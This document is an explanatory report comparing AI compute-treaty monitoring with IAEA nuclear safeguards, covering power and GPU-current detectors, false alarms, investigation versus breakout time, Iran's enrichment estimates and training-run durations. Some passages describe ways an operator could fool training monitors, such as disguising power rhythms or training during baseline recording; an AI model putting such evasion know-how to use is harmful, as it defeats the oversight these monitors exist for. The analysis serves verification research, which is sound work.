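# Investigation time versus breakout time for disputed AI training runs

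## What happens when a monitored AI cluster raises an alarm

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Because the states involved would not trust one another to comply, the proposals include monitoring each large data center with inspectors, cameras, and sensors in or around the chips. If a sensor signals that a data center may be breaking the cap, someone has to investigate, and the suspected computation may finish first. Whether the investigators find out in time depends on investigation time, which runs from the alarm to an authoritative finding, and breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control for how long a state needs to get from its first act of cheating to the thing the agreement forbids.

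No international agreement to monitor AI clusters is in force. The fullest text available is a November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, gather AI chips into monitored facilities, and inspect suspected sites, which would have to grant access within 24 hours.

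### What the agreements would limit

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers in many small steps. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other learning methods. This covers both the expensive initial training on huge amounts of data and the later refinement of an existing model. During training, developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. Training can resume from a checkpoint after a crash, a move to other machines or an order to stop.

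A run's size is usually measured by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations, it uses. The draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require prior approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. One NVIDIA H100, an AI chip rated at 990 trillion operations a second, would need about 32 years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. Developers therefore spread large runs over thousands of chips, connected by a network fast enough for them to keep exchanging results. A group of chips that can work on one run in this way is a cluster. The draft sets a low threshold for monitoring, covering any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s.

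Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training. They settle for counting operations, which are fairly easy to define and measure. Operations also require chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are physical objects, so states can place verifiable controls on them more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. But on an estimate that the MIRI draft cites, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so after one year at that rate, training an equally capable model would stay below the ban's threshold. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

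### How hardware can report on chip use

Monitoring can rely on people instead of devices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Four include both sensors outside the chips and mechanisms on the chips themselves, and three provide for re-running work that the operator had declared.

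With a sensor outside the chip, the simplest being a power meter, the verifier does not have to trust hardware the operator controls. In a training run, the chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and then calculate again, about once a second, so the facility's power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer queries, normally has no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, when set to a 1% false-alarm rate on readings from compliant facilities.

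Sensors can also sit much closer to the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI work. The monitor used a statistical model fitted only to permitted activity (idling and inference) and raised an alarm when the current departed from that pattern. It detected all 188 episodes in which prohibited training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

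Re-running works more like an audit. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, and the verifier repeats a sample of the entries in a data center that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The goal is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation to have taken place. An alarm under this method means that the register has a gap or that a declared job gave a different result when repeated.

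### Why an alarm is not a verdict

A hardware alarm means that a cluster's activity may break the agreement, or that the monitors can no longer confirm that the cluster complies. The state that hosts the cluster becomes the accused state as soon as the alarm is raised, whether or not it has broken the agreement.

An operator whose cluster raises an alarm may have cheated, but Kimpson and colleagues state that their detector establishes only that the power trace has a persistent rhythm like that of training. A bulk evaluation of an existing model can produce the same kind of rhythm, as can a program unrelated to AI that loops at the right speed. On the chip they tested, the card's own power-management circuit also added an oscillation whenever the load varied. A compliant operator could set off the alarm through any of these.

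Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an error rate of 1% per window means about three false alarms a day at every compliant facility. The same team tried a rule that multiplies the evidence from successive windows and raises an alarm once the product passes 1,000. This rule gave only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of compliant operation, but it takes longer to flag a run. No single window can contribute more than a factor of about 35, so even the most blatant run goes unflagged for ten minutes. Against the best disguise the team devised, the rule caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. All of these results come from a model of data center power that is not based on measurements from a real facility.

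The GPU sensor has a similar problem. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs with one sensor each would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on one event, and any sensible system would combine readings from many sensors before alerting anyone. Still, nobody could treat an alarm from a single sensor as proof.

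Some alarms come from missing information. Sensors break, cables come loose, and a monitor can start from a bad baseline. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline recording of permitted work, the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. It is worse if the operator secretly trains a model during the baseline recording, because the monitor could then miss later training. A lost signal is hard to judge because a broken sensor and a sabotaged one can look identical from outside. Under the MIRI draft, the operator would have to power off the chips whenever the available methods cannot give sufficient assurance, even if the cause of the lost signal is still unknown.

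Finally, both sides may agree on what the chips did and still disagree on whether it was allowed. The draft has a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement, and it lets the treaty's technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A state could describe a large run as medical research, and a rival might not believe it. The same problem arises in proposals for companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI developers disclose how they divide their computing power, and they devote a whole supplement to where research on capabilities ends and other research begins.

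Such disputes would often be about the size of a run, because a facility with permission for small training runs would set off the same detector as one with a prohibited run. The beat in the power trace shows that something like training is happening, but not how much. Total energy use is of limited help. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips showing that in the worst case a power trace could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the declared machine's capacity. Further restrictions, such as letting the verifier re-run the declared work, lowered this to 5.9% at best. Narrowing the uncertainty this way is itself an investigation, which takes time and the operator's cooperation.

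### The periods on one timeline

Five periods matter from the start of a violation to its end.

| Period | Begins with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | the start of the violation | the alarm |
| Investigation time | the alarm | an authoritative finding on whether a violation took place |
| Response time | the finding | the moment other states' action takes effect |
| Breakout time | the start of the violation | the prohibited result |
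| Remaining run time | the alarm | the prohibited result |

Remaining run time is thus breakout time minus detection delay, and the agreement works as intended only if

investigation time + response time < remaining run time.

In a hypothetical case, a prohibited run needs 60 days and the alarm sounds on day 5, leaving 55 days. If the inquiry takes 40 days and other states need 20 more for their response to take effect, the response comes five days too late despite the early alarm. Even if detection had taken three seconds instead of five days, the response would have taken effect only as the run ended. Fast sensors are therefore not enough on their own, because the finding and the response must also come before the prohibited result exists.

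The start and end of the timeline are both less clear than the table suggests. The start depends on when a run first violates the agreement. If the agreement only set a cap, a run would not violate it until it passed the cap, and by then a model of roughly the prohibited size would already exist. The MIRI draft avoids this by requiring states to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it begins. A secret run on its way past 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore a violation from the outset, and investigators have the whole run to catch it.

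A checkpoint from late in a training run is already a working model, perhaps nearly as capable as the finished one. A state that expects to lose its cluster can save a checkpoint and stop early, so investigators may have less time than the operator's schedule implies. Breakout time may also be longer than a single run. Scher and colleagues use the term for the whole path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and one run past the cap would not necessarily lead there. Other states might still have time to act after such a run, but they would have lost the easiest moment to do so.

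### Why a finished run is hard to undo

A training run produces a file of model weights. The largest models have up to trillions of weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary storage drive. The accused state can copy the file in secret and keep the copies anywhere. Running the model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so closing the original cluster would not stop the state from using the model.

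Inspectors could demand deletion. Engineers are working on ways to prove that a particular machine has wiped its memory, but such a proof would not show whether a copy exists in another building. The MIRI draft in effect accepts this limit for models that are already public. It counts between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights, and concludes that preventing people from using them is not feasible. It tries instead to prevent large amounts of further training. It also warns that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures.

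A late finding would still let other states impose penalties or watch more closely for the next run, but it could not restore the situation the agreement was meant to preserve.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The field has draft treaty texts and many proposed monitoring methods, but the hardware is less developed. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on data center computation could not yet be verified, but could be after about five years of serious effort. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe that existing rules that use training compute as a criterion rely on developers' own reports for enforcement, because no technical means of verifying training exists.

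In a letter on July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the U.S. government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development and, according to Fortune (2026), called for international coordination in building them. Some prototypes exist. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm is building on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, in which devices on the network cables record traffic so that a verifier can recompute the work. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with instruments and lets a government-funded team try to defeat them. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a method for the related problem of proving which model wrote a given answer. Constantin (2026) reported it under the label "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic's FlashProve can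 prove which AI model really answered you*.

A rack is much easier to monitor than a data center with tens of thousands of chips controlled by a hostile government. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, an overview by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that if states agreed on a training pause now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and check on one another with inspectors and satellites. The new tools would be used later, to bring the machines back into use. Scher and colleagues likewise expect to start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and they add that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

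## How nuclear safeguards set time limits and how nuclear breakout is estimated

There is no official time limit for detecting a prohibited AI training run, but nuclear inspectors have worked with official limits since the late 1970s because they too worry that a violator could finish before being caught. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks, called safeguards, to verify that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept these safeguards.

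### From a bomb's worth of material to an inspection schedule

The standard safeguards agreement gives inspectors the task of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of its declared peaceful use. The agreement does not put numbers on "timely" or "significant". The physicist Thomas Cochran recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) that a group of technical advisers worked on the problem for several years and gave the IAEA their estimates in 1977.

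The reasoning begins with a significant quantity, which the IAEA (2002) defines in the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary as roughly the amount of material at which a bomb becomes possible, allowing for processing losses. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For uranium the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg if it is less enriched.

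Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. It depends on the material's form. Metal only needs casting and machining, whereas an oxide must first be converted to metal. Spent reactor fuel is intensely radioactive, and the state must chemically separate the plutonium from it. Ordinary reactor fuel made of low-enriched uranium needs much more enrichment before it is usable in a bomb.

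| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These conversion times assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They cover only the work on the nuclear material, not its transport to the workshop or the final assembly. Few states would be so well prepared. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains that the agency made this assumption because, when it set its goals, it could not rule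 out that a state had the necessary technical capability. The agency therefore planned for the fastest route open to a prepared violator.

The timeliness goal is the longest the IAEA aims to go before detecting a diversion. According to the 2001 glossary, it should correspond approximately to the conversion time. The agency set the goal at one month for unirradiated material that is directly usable in a weapon, three months for such material in irradiated fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation.

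The goals determine how often inspectors visit. To detect within a month that a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing, inspectors have to check the plutonium about once a month, in person or through seals and cameras. For low-enriched uranium, a yearly check can meet the goal. A check done on schedule can still miss a diversion, because inspectors measure only a sample of the items. The IAEA plans for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, with the higher levels for material closest to use in a weapon.

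All of this concerns the detection delay in the timeline of an AI alarm. If that delay may be as long as the conversion time, the alarm can sound just as the violator finishes, leaving no time for an investigation or a response. The problem is worse for metal, because a state that needed ten days to convert it and went undetected for the full month would have had its bomb parts for almost three weeks before anyone raised a question.

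### Whether the figures still apply

The IAEA wrote the goals into a rulebook called the Safeguards Criteria, which it developed between 1988 and 1995 and applied similarly in every state. By then the discovery of a secret weapons program in Iraq had shown the weakness of watching only declared sites. The agency began to assess each state's nuclear activities as a whole, and it now writes a tailored plan for each state, called a state-level approach. If a state has accepted wider inspection rights under an additional protocol, and the IAEA has found no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity there, the agency can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It calls this the broader conclusion, and may then inspect the state less often.

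The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary has an entry that lists the goals of one month, three months and one year. The next edition (IAEA, 2022) keeps the significant quantities and conversion times unchanged but has no such entry in its section on safeguards concepts. Detection time used to mean the maximum time that may elapse before discovery. It now means an estimate of the time available to detect one step on a state's path to weapon material. The 2022 edition also adds the term "performance target", which covers measures such as the probability of detecting a diversion within a set period. The agency chooses the target for each state.

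The old goals remain the default. The 2022 glossary still relates the frequency of most routine inspections to "timeliness detection goals" without giving their values, but the 2014 IAEA document lists the same three values as before. Under that document, activities based on the Safeguards Criteria would remain the primary basis for work at declared facilities in states without the broader conclusion. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, James Larrimore, a former IAEA official who helped write the Criteria, describes four decades of continuity. The only change he records is that the goal for spent fuel at reactors went from three months to a year under the lighter regime for trusted states. The agency reasoned that it would probably notice a state secretly preparing to reprocess the fuel.

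The number of states that have moved off the default is less clear. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, counts 132 states with tailored plans, called state-level approaches. Of these, 67 have the broader conclusion. All but one of the other 65 have not earned it, so having a tailored plan does not by itself mean having longer time limits.

Outsiders can no longer check whether the IAEA meets its goals. In 2000 it fully met them at 85% of the facilities that held directly usable material and partly met them at another 7%, according to *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. When that paper appeared, the agency's internal guidelines still required minimum timeliness goals, but its yearly implementation report no longer gave the results. Three American officials, Goodman, Adams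 and Lockwood, argue in *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* (2019) that the tailored system needs explicit targets too, because without them the agency could not work out how often to inspect or judge afterward whether it had inspected enough.

Secret sites do not fit this scheme well. A declared store of plutonium has a known quantity and a date of last inspection, so the IAEA can calculate when it must look again. It has no such date for an undeclared plant. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022) expects targets to specify how often analysts should review particular kinds of information and how often inspectors should visit. Such targets measure effort and do not guarantee that a violation will be found within a certain number of weeks. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty with a cluster outside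 the monitoring system.

### The dispute over the one-month goal

Cochran, who worked on nuclear policy at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, accepts the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal and tests it against the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had probably not produced enough enriched uranium for that bomb before July 14, 1945, and the last finished parts left New Mexico by air on July 26. Allowing two days for the journey from Tennessee, he concludes that Los Alamos made the last parts in nine days or less. A state building a design with fewer parts today could presumably do as well.

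He is therefore puzzled that the agency allows itself a month. He thinks the goal should equal the lower end of the conversion range, which is about a week for metal. He also thinks the upper end of the range for compounds, three weeks, is too generous, because a small shielded laboratory could turn several bombs' worth of plutonium compound into metal in a few days. By the NRDC's estimates, the significant quantities are also about eight times too large, and smaller quantities could shorten the conversion times further.

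Cochran also objects that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from making a weapon, or for the IAEA's staff to write a report for the agency's governing board and the board to take the matter to the UN Security Council. No inspection schedule can fix this, because the conversion time is shorter than the time governments need to respond. He concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to have enrichment plants or to hold a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal or other unirradiated form.

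In defense of the goals, the advisers offered their figures only as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such, as Cochran himself notes. Besides detection, the safeguards agreement names a second purpose, which is to deter diversion through the risk of early discovery. Deterrence does not require inspectors to catch every diversion in time, as long as a government considering one believes that they might.

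Inspectors can raise that risk by being unpredictable. If visits come on fixed dates a month apart, a state can remove its metal the day after one and finish long before the next. If visits instead come at random, once a month on average, a state that needs 7 to 10 days faces a 21% to 28% chance that inspectors arrive before it is done. The IAEA uses short-notice and unannounced inspections. By the end of 2013 it also had 278 remote monitoring systems running in 123 facilities, and these can reveal tampering between visits.

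The IAEA glossary describes deterrence as essentially non-quantifiable, so there is no way to measure whether a risk of that size deters anyone. Deterrence also depends on what happens after detection, because a government that expects to have a bomb before others can act may accept being caught. Larrimore, who generally defends the system, describes its principal goal as early warning, so that governments have time to prevent a breakout. By that standard, Cochran is right about metal and other unirradiated weapon material. The timeliness goals make sense as a rule for how often to inspect, but they are little help in judging whether anyone could still intervene.

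### How a breakout estimate works

The IAEA's conversion times are generic, and apply equally to any state that holds the same material. A breakout estimate concerns one particular state with a known stock and known equipment. In the usual nuclear sense, breakout time is how long the state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it started now and stopped hiding. The calculation is a division:

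breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ enrichment capacity

Most states that enrich uranium use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The number of SWU needed depends on how enriched the starting material is, how enriched the product must be, and how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. Leaving more in the waste requires more starting material but fewer SWU, so the operator finishes sooner.

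The table shows the separative work needed to produce 25 kg of uranium enriched to 93.5%, slightly less than one significant quantity. The first four rows use Cochran's figures. The last row applies the same standard formula to uranium already enriched to 60%. The final column shows the work divided by a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Starting uranium (kg) | Work needed (SWU) | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
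|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 0.25% | 5,057 | 5,422 | 396 days |
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 0.5% | 11,020 | 4,021 | 294 days |
| Reactor fuel (4%) | 0.25% | 622 | 1,769 | 129 days |
| Reactor fuel (4%) | 2% | 1,144 | 894 | 65 days |
| Highly enriched (60%) | 20% | 46 | 72 | 5 days |

With the same machines, the time falls from more than a year to less than a week. Enrichment works by removing the other isotopes, and nearly all of that removal happens early, so uranium at 60% is much more than two thirds of the way to 90%. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, an operator has to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4%, another 163 to reach 60%, and then only 4 more to reach weapons grade. A stock of enriched uranium is in effect stored work, which the state may have done months or years earlier, quite possibly under inspection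 and without breaking any rule.

### The estimates for Iran

Governments have published such figures most often for Iran. In April 2015, while negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear program, the U.S. State Department put the breakout time at two to three months. The deal reached that July was designed to raise it to at least one year for at least ten years by changing both terms of the division. Iran could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, each of which did somewhat less than one SWU a year. It could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to at most 3.67%. That plant is a little smaller than the one in the table, where breakout from natural uranium takes 294 to 396 days, so the one-year target is roughly consistent with the arithmetic.

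The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran later added more and faster centrifuges, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60%. Official estimates of breakout time fell accordingly. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that Iran could make one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days. In July 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks. The Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment in May 2025 was "probably less than one week". Faster centrifuges contributed, but the stock of 60% uranium alone would have been enough, because the last step from 60% takes five days even at 5,000 SWU a year.

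Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The IAEA estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. IAEA inspectors then lost access to the stock. In November the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's declared material and that verification was long overdue. The timeliness goal for uranium at 60%, which counts as directly usable, was one month, and about five months had passed.

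From then on, outsiders had no measured value for either term of the division, because they did not know how much of the stock Iran could still reach or how many working centrifuges it had left. Any damage in the 2026 war would have changed both again. The breakout estimate is very sensitive to these unknowns. With 46 kg of the 60% material and 200 surviving centrifuges, each doing 5 SWU a year, Iran could produce the uranium for a bomb in about 26 days. If no centrifuges survived, it would first have to build a new plant, and the breakout time would depend mostly on construction. A single figure for the period after June 2025 is therefore mainly a judgment about what survived, and it deserves less confidence than estimates from the years when inspectors could weigh the material.

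### What the estimates leave out

A breakout estimate covers only the time needed to produce weapons-grade uranium, which is usually still a gas at that point. The state then has to turn it into metal, shape the parts and build a weapon around them. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran could produce the material in less than two weeks but would need several more months to make a weapon. The IAEA's conversion time for the same kind of compound is one to three weeks. Most of the difference is presumably because the agency assumes that everything else is ready, which is useful for planning inspections but may not be true of any real state at a given moment.

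The standard calculation also covers only known plants. Cochran quotes an estimate by Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer, that a centrifuge plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square meters of floor, the area of two tennis courts. Cochran judges that a few hundred centrifuges are easy to hide from inspectors and foreign intelligence. That many centrifuges would take years to produce enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, but only weeks from a stock enriched to 60%. A secret plant and a declared stock are therefore much more dangerous together than separately.

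The historical record supports the concern about hidden sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a review of how well past monitoring systems worked, reports that the IAEA's older safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although others discovered the programs, or the states abandoned them, before any weapon existed. The stronger system, which includes the additional protocol, has had no known major failure. That record is encouraging but rests on little evidence, because only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations under the strongest systems.

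A short breakout time does not show that a state has decided to build a weapon. For more than two years, Iran was within two weeks of having the material for one, but as far as is publicly known, it did not take the last step. Other governments can use the estimate to judge how much time they would have if Iran took that step.

### What carries over to AI

The IAEA's method would work for AI training with little change. The drafters of an agreement would choose the result they want to prevent, work out how quickly a state could reach it after preparing everything else in advance, and use that time to set the deadline for detection. An agency that planned around a typical developer, with its usual delays and failed experiments, would act too late against a state that had rehearsed. The drafters would also have to subtract the time needed to investigate and respond, which the IAEA did not do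 when it set its nuclear goals.

The breakout formula also has a close counterpart for training runs, which divides the arithmetic operations still needed by the number the cluster can perform in a day. Existing models and saved checkpoints correspond to the enriched stock, because they contain training already done. A state that lawfully trains a model to just below the cap would have much less left to do than one starting from nothing. Time limits for AI would therefore have to vary with what a state already has, as the nuclear goals vary between metal and reactor fuel. An agency could also follow nuclear practice by allowing longer limits where a state has accepted wider inspection.

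The nuclear figures do not apply to AI. The estimate of seven to ten days is for casting and machining metal, and a figure from 1945 still supports it. The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for more than four decades. But the MIRI draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of AI capability falls about threefold a year. If the amount of uranium needed for a weapon fell at that rate, the 25 kg in a significant quantity would shrink to about 8 kg after one year and less than 1 kg after three. Any time limit for AI would therefore need regular revision, and the agency responsible would need the authority to shorten it without renegotiating the treaty.

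A state with enough weapons-grade uranium still needs weeks or months to build a weapon, during which others may find out and act. A finished AI model can be used immediately, so a breakout estimate that stops at the end of training leaves out much less than one that stops at the end of uranium enrichment.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI investigators in gathering evidence. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. Enrichment also tends to leave particles on surfaces, which inspectors can swab long afterward. A chip carries no such residue after a prohibited run, so investigators depend on records made at the time. Baker still expects that, with enough preparation, the main obstacles to verifying AI agreements (secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents) would be no worse than those states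 overcame in nuclear arms control.

Monitoring of AI training can detect a violation sooner than nuclear safeguards can, because a nuclear inspector who visits monthly may learn of a diversion weeks late. But the IAEA has far fewer false alarms to resolve, because it tests accounting data at intervals of weeks or months instead of every few minutes, and it usually accepts a false-alarm probability of 5% or less.

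## How long a prohibited training run takes

The length of a training run follows from a simple division:

run time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved)

The peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Chips in a training run fall well short of it because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because large clusters regularly stop and restart when a component fails. Developers of large models typically achieve between 30% and 50% of the peak.

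### Three example runs

Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as an H100, and the developer achieves 40% of it. Each chip then contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Run | Total operations | Chips | Cluster speed (operations a second) | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 days |
| B | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 29 days |
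| C | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1,000,000 | 4 × 10²⁰ | 145 days |

Run A is just large enough to fall under the ban in the MIRI draft. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is five times the size of run B and a tenth the size of run C. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, the largest runs would reach the size of run C around the end of 2026.

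The assumed 40% of peak speed is plausible but slightly high. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. In the same article, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips. On 200,000 of the example chips, such a run would last 145 days.

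Small differences in the assumptions change the estimate a good deal. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, whereas the assumptions above give 18 days. They assume that the chips run at 50% of peak speed instead of 40%, and they use a less precise number format, which doubles an H100's peak speed. The number format is therefore the first thing to check when comparing two breakout estimates.

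### How long real runs have taken

Epoch AI also publishes training times for 13 runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. The runs lasted between 14 and 180 days, with a median of 90. The last column of the table shows how long seven of them would have taken on run B's cluster of 100,000 chips.

| Model | Published | Operations | Actual time (days) | Time on run B's cluster (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
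| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 6 |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 14 |
| MegaScale (ByteDance, Peking University) | February 2024 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 21 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 11 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 101 |
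| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 | 0.8 |

Falcon-180B and MegaScale needed almost the same number of operations, but one run lasted more than eight times as long as the other. The six largest runs on the full list, all above 10²⁵ operations, took between 89 and 104 days, although the biggest was about 32 times the size of the smallest. Apparently developers choose a run of about three months and use as many chips as that requires. The durations therefore reflect what suits companies, and a state in a hurry could finish much faster by using more chips.

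Epoch AI found that training time for 38 leading language models released since 2020 grew about 1.4-fold a year. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, which the trend would reach in about 2027, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for better chips and algorithms. But much of the increase came early. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020 and GPT-4 took 95, and the largest runs of the following two years took about as long as GPT-4's. The newest entry on the list of durations is from July 2025, so the list does not cover 2026. It also leaves out models fine-tuned from existing ones, which matter a great deal for breakout.

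The nine-month ceiling might not apply to a violator. An agreement that restricted research and new chips would reduce the benefit of waiting to start a run, so a state with a small hidden cluster might accept a run of several years.

### How quickly a large cluster would cross the proposed limits

Article IV of the MIRI draft sets the limits on training. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and caps further training of models that predate the agreement at 10²³. A run above 10²² may start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the facility have approved it in writing, and it may use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. *Article IV*, a version of the text on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about superintelligence, has the same numerical limits but lets a run go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days. In both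 versions, a state that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it.

Other proposals would allow much more. Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four of the eight proposals they compared. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ operations. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would ban runs above 10²⁷ and require a license from 10²⁵. Anthony Aguirre uses the same two figures in *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human. He accepts that computation is a very imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but defends a hard cap because outsiders can measure and verify computation.

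The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of that, or roughly 105,000 H100s. The middle column of times below therefore approximates Horinger, and the last column approximates Colossus 2. All the times assume the same chips as in runs A to C, with the whole cluster working on a single run.

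| Limit (operations) | What it triggers | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval (MIRI) | 42 minutes | 4 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of older models (MIRI) | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Ban (MIRI) | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 28 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | Ban (Al Ramiah); license (Miotti, Aguirre) | 29 days | 2.9 days | 5 hours |
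| 10²⁷ | Ban (Miotti, Aguirre) | 7.9 years | 289 days | 19 days |

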